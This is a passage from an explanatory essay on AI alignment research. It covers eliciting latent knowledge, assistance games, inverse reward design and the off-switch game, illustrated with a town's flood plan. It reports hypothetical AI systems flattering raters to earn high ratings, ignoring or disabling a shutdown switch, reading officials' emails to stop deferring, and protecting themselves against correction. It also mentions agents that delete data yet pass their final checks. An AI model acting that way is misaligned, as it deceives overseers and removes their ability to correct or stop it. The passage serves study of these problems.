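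There is reason to expect better results elsewhere. The researchers chose the harder cases partly because other models often got them wrong, and the best judge averaged 96% on the easier ones. Newer models may also do better. But the recording contained all the evidence, and no judge had to predict anything. AgentHorizon therefore measures only how well judges see what has already happened, under better conditions than the officials have.

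Approving single steps may be harder for AI judges than assessing whole tasks. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs by AI agents. Human annotators had marked a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, which is close to the standard that MONA needs. No model found the first mistake in more than 26.8% of software runs or 32.3% of computer-use runs. Some runs passed their final check despite doing serious damage along the way, such as deleting the only copy of an experiment to free disk space.

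The same study shows that training can improve this skill. A small model called Scout, trained on the human labels, found first mistakes more often than the much larger models did. When Scout chose among several attempts by an agent, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a computer-use test and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software test. Scout also worked on scientific tasks, which it had not been trained on.

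Scout learned from steps that people could label with fair agreement. Such agreement would be harder to get for decisions whose effects take years to appear. Chen and colleagues warn that training signals and tests may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, a model could learn a mistaken idea of a good step and still pass the test.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI system may know that the ground is unsound even when no judge or assistant can tell. In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of getting the system to report this, which they called eliciting latent knowledge.

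In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. It predicts what the cameras will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the series whose predicted footage looks best. One series might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look perfect, but the system's internal model of the vault may well represent the theft, because the system used that model to predict the footage.

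Developers could train a second network, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would fit those cases equally well:

- **The direct translator** finds what the system knows and puts it into words.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as the answer.

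The translator and the simulator differ only when the person is wrong, and people can't label those cases correctly because they don't know they are wrong. This is another form of the problem from the theory of partial observation, but here the system's own knowledge might solve it. Better assistants would let people label more cases, but some thefts could still fool everyone. Christiano and colleagues considered several training methods that might favour the translator, and for each one they described a situation in which it could produce the simulator instead.

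A solution would give the officials much of the information they can't observe themselves. They could ask whether the embankment stands on mud and get the system's honest best estimate. A solution would also help them predict outcomes, as far as the system's own predictions were good, but it wouldn't tell them how much the churchyard is worth.

The 2021 work sketches a way to judge long-run outcomes through people's later deliberation. The system would predict what verdict people would reach on the town as it might be in 20 years, if they thought about it for a long time in good conditions. Today's officials would only have to judge whether the next short period of deliberation was a good one, using honest answers about whether the people in it were safe, well informed and free from manipulation. The people at the end of that period would judge the next one, and so on until someone was ready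 to give a verdict on the outcome.

This is the only proposal here that addresses sight, foresight and values together, but it is the least developed. It needs a reporter that nobody knows how to train, and predictions of what people would think after long reflection, which nobody could check. It is also close to asking an ideal advisor, so different people might still reach different verdicts. Christiano had already worried in 2014 that thinking for a very long time could change a person's priorities in surprising ways. He was more comfortable relying on what someone would say after thinking for a few hours. That is easier to predict, but it leaves much less time to consider 20 years of floods.

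## Treating feedback as evidence about an unknown utility

Training pushes a system towards a high score, whether developers reward ratings, measurements or approval. Another proposal keeps the officials' ratings but gives the system a different aim, which is to do what is best by the town's own utility. The system never observes that utility and uses the ratings only as evidence about it.

### Two objectives for the same ratings

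Daniel Dewey set out an early version of this approach in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that reinforcement learning produces agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this does not match human goals. His alternative agent starts with many possible utility functions and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities as it acts and observes. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent chooses an action by considering every possible future history and weighting the utility functions by the probabilities it would assign them in that future.

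The two kinds of system therefore maximise different averages over possible histories:

ratings: average of (sum of the ratings in the history)

utility: average of (sum over utility functions U of P(U, given the history) × U(history))

In the second formula, a rating matters only because it makes some utility functions more probable than others.

Suppose an assistant has to choose between a wall that would cut through the churchyard and a scheme to flood meadows upstream. It thinks the town is equally likely to care most about dry streets or about the churchyard. In the first case, the wall is worth 10 and the meadows 0, and in the second the values are reversed. Before choosing, the assistant shows the officials a draft of the wall plan, which they rate either 10 or 0. The draft can be plain, or it can flatter the officials and leave out the churchyard.

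| Draft | Chance of a 10 if the town prefers dry streets | Chance of a 10 if it prefers the churchyard | Average rating | Average utility of the scheme chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 20% | 5 | 8 |
| Flattering | 100% | 100% | 10 | 5 |

A system that maximises ratings writes the flattering draft, because it gets a 10 under both hypotheses. That rating therefore carries no information, and the system would have to choose a scheme at 50–50 odds. A system that maximises expected utility writes the plain draft, because its rating helps the system choose. If the plain draft gets a 10, the probability that the town prefers dry streets rises to 80%, so the wall has an expected utility of 8. If it gets a 0, the meadows have that expected utility instead.

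The second system also can't gain by aiming for a particular rating. After a plain draft, its probability is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, which averages to the 50% it started with. This assumes that it knows how each draft affects the officials and that it can't change what the town wants, unlike the system in the earlier example, which could change what Bob wanted.

### Learning as a two-player game

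*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the idea as a game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Both therefore do best when the person teaches the robot what they want and the robot learns from it. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games.

In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples, and a robot has to find out in what proportion. The person can make two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Two staples are then worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will conclude that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She should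 therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later.

People can therefore use feedback to send a message as well as to report what they like. An official might give a decent plan a 0 to draw attention to the churchyard, and a system that took the score literally would conclude the plan was worthless.

Teaching can also resolve ambiguities that ordinary behaviour leaves open, such as when the best action for one goal is also among the best for another. Suppose the first goal has one best action and the second has two, including that one. If a perfectly rational person takes the shared action, the probability of the first goal rises from 50% to only 67%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that the probability has a ceiling like this whenever one goal's best actions are a subset of another's.

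The best pair of strategies requires the person and the robot to coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is infeasible with real people. Solving the games was also slow. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person acts rationally.

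### When the stated goal is only a clue

A reward function that a designer writes by hand can also serve as evidence. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues assume that designers choose a reward function because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

P(written reward, given true reward) is proportional to exp(β × average true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

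Here β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, but the robot later encounters lava. Reward functions that give lava −10, 0 or +10 would all have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot should treat them as equally likely, whichever one she wrote down.

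Uncertainty alone does not make the robot avoid lava. The three values average 0, so a robot that maximises average reward behaves exactly as if lava were certain to be harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the robot plan for the worst of the plausible reward functions. In simple simulations, this reliably kept the robot out of the lava. The robot did less well when it identified terrain using a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes labelled lava as the target.

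The drawback of planning for the worst is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The researchers expect that asking the designer further questions will be important. Similarly, if the town's officials have only rated embankments, a system should ask them before relying on a predicted rating for an automatic flood barrier.

### Why a system might accept being switched off

A system that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about the goal can change this. The robot in the paper's model can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to stop it.

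Suppose a flood plan is worth 10 if the system has understood the town correctly and −20 if it hasn't, and switching off is worth 0. The table compares a system that is 70% sure of its understanding with one that is 95% sure.

| What the system does | Expected utility, 70% sure | Expected utility, 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Lets officials decide, if they never make mistakes | 7.0 | 9.5 |
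| Lets officials decide, if they are wrong 20% of the time | 4.4 | 7.4 |

If the officials never make mistakes, both systems do best by letting them decide, because the officials stop the plan only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any belief that allows the plan to turn out well or badly. The off switch is useful to the system because the person who controls it knows more about the utility, so a switch triggered at random would not be useful in this way.

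If the officials are wrong 20% of the time, the system that is 95% sure does better by ignoring them. It would defer only to officials who are wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. But an overconfident system could also ignore competent officials.

Designers can't solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible, because it would be bad at choosing which plans to propose. In the analysis, a system is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding more uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

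### Wrong models of human error

What a system infers from feedback depends on how it models people's mistakes. If the assistant in the wall example wrongly assumed that ratings of flattering drafts were as informative as ratings of plain ones, it would be 80% sure after every flattering draft that the town wanted the wall, but it would be right only half the time.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when an observer assumes that people are roughly rational but they in fact have a particular bias. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a bigger one further off. The observer concludes that the distant reward is not much better. Using the wrong model of the person harmed inference far more than the differences between biases did, and some biases improved inference when the observer knew about them.

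*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate the model of human behaviour has to be. It first shows that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof places the model's error at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

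Their second result is more hopeful. Under an assumption about how smoothly behaviour depends on reward,

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error of the model

Here c is a constant that measures how strongly the assumption holds, and the model's error is the KL divergence between actual and predicted behaviour. Halving this error halves the limit on the reward error, although the limit is loose if c is small.

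Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. The estimate of the pad's location improved as the model of the pilot shifted from near-perfect play towards an imitation of these players. This is reassuring, but the system had to infer only one number. The theorem also assumes that enough data would single out the true reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed is impossible without assumptions about how people plan. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the guarantee when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone knowing.

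Such errors can also remove a system's reason to obey an off switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal chances, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a misplaced sign in the program makes the system count the −50 as +54. People tell the system to shut down when the risky action is worth −50. A faulty system correctly infers that it is in this case, but goes ahead because it expects 54. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the game can earn otherwise.

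Forcing the system to obey the shutdown command solves this version of the problem, but a faulty system will still avoid situations in which people can give the command, if it can. Carey points out that the theorems about deference assume the system has the right beliefs about utility, but people most need an off switch when those beliefs are wrong. He suggests a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can check and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty.

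### When the system has nothing left to learn

The off-switch game leaves out the option of disabling the switch, learning about the utility in some other way and then deciding what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this as a limitation. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, argues that a capable system would prefer this option, an objection known as the problem of "fully updated deference".

In the table above, the system that was 70% sure could expect 7 if it let perfect officials decide. Suppose it could instead block the switch and read the officials' emails until it knew what the town wanted. It could then go ahead with its plan, worth 10, if the town wanted it, or change to another plan worth 4 if not. That averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The system had a reason to defer only because the officials knew something it didn't, and it loses that reason once it learns this.

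If the system has understood the town, the town gains too. The danger is that all the utility functions it considers are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. The AI has a reason to ask them, but once it knows the colour, it has no reason to let anyone stop it.

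The article also includes replies from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game. He says an AI could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other utility function a probability of zero. An AI that started with a broad range of possibilities would act cautiously and ask permission. Continuing to observe is also an action, so the AI should let people object unless it is sure that observing is harmless. He adds that even if the designers left out the true utility function, one that captured 99.9% of its value would probably still leave people much better off than without the AI.

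Yudkowsky answers that an AI can stop deferring before it is certain. It stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and then acts on the average of the utility functions it still considers possible. It can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He expects that for any learning rule people can now write, this average would be far from human values. A correct rule would produce an AI that acted well, but if people had made a mistake in the rule, they would be unable to correct the AI.

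Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nothing would correct. The flood plan partly supports both sides. News about repairs and floods will keep arriving for 20 years, so the system should have reason to stay uncertain for a long time. But if its model of the officials leaves out an error they all share, more ratings from them could make it more confident in the wrong answer.

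### Attempts with language models

Until recently, assistance games had at most about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400 possible goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the design. An assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning barely helped, so they trained a network to predict the design and the person's next moves, and used these predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

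With a simulated builder, the assistant placed about 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper placed about 3%. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed one misplaced block, the new assistant often removed similar ones. The researchers did not compare it with RLHF, partly because single moves would be difficult to judge.

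During training, the software knew the design of every house and could reward the assistant for matching it, but nobody has such a design for the town's utility. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots this way by having one language model play a person with a written task while another judges whether the chatbot completed it. A chatbot that fooled the simulated person would still get a low reward if the judge recognized the deception. But the written task would stand in for what the person wants, and the reward would again depend on a judge.

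*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models without further training. Its method, REVOIR, prompts a language model to list what a user might mean and to score how well each possibility fits the conversation. It then simulates the answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve the result. It asks the question only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user. In the wall example, an honest rating raises expected utility from 5 to 8, so it would be worth getting if asking for it reduced utility by less than 3.

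On a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer, asking first often brought no benefit, and REVOIR adapted to this. Ordinary reasoning models did not, and they asked fewer questions the more reasoning effort they used. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instead trains a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask clarifying questions by rewarding it for the hidden details it recovers from a simulated user.

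These results show that language models can make good use of uncertainty about what a user means. But the users were also language models, each given a written intention or preference for the assistant to discover. The officials could tell such an assistant how much they care about the churchyard, but they couldn't tell it about a fault in their flood map that they haven't noticed.
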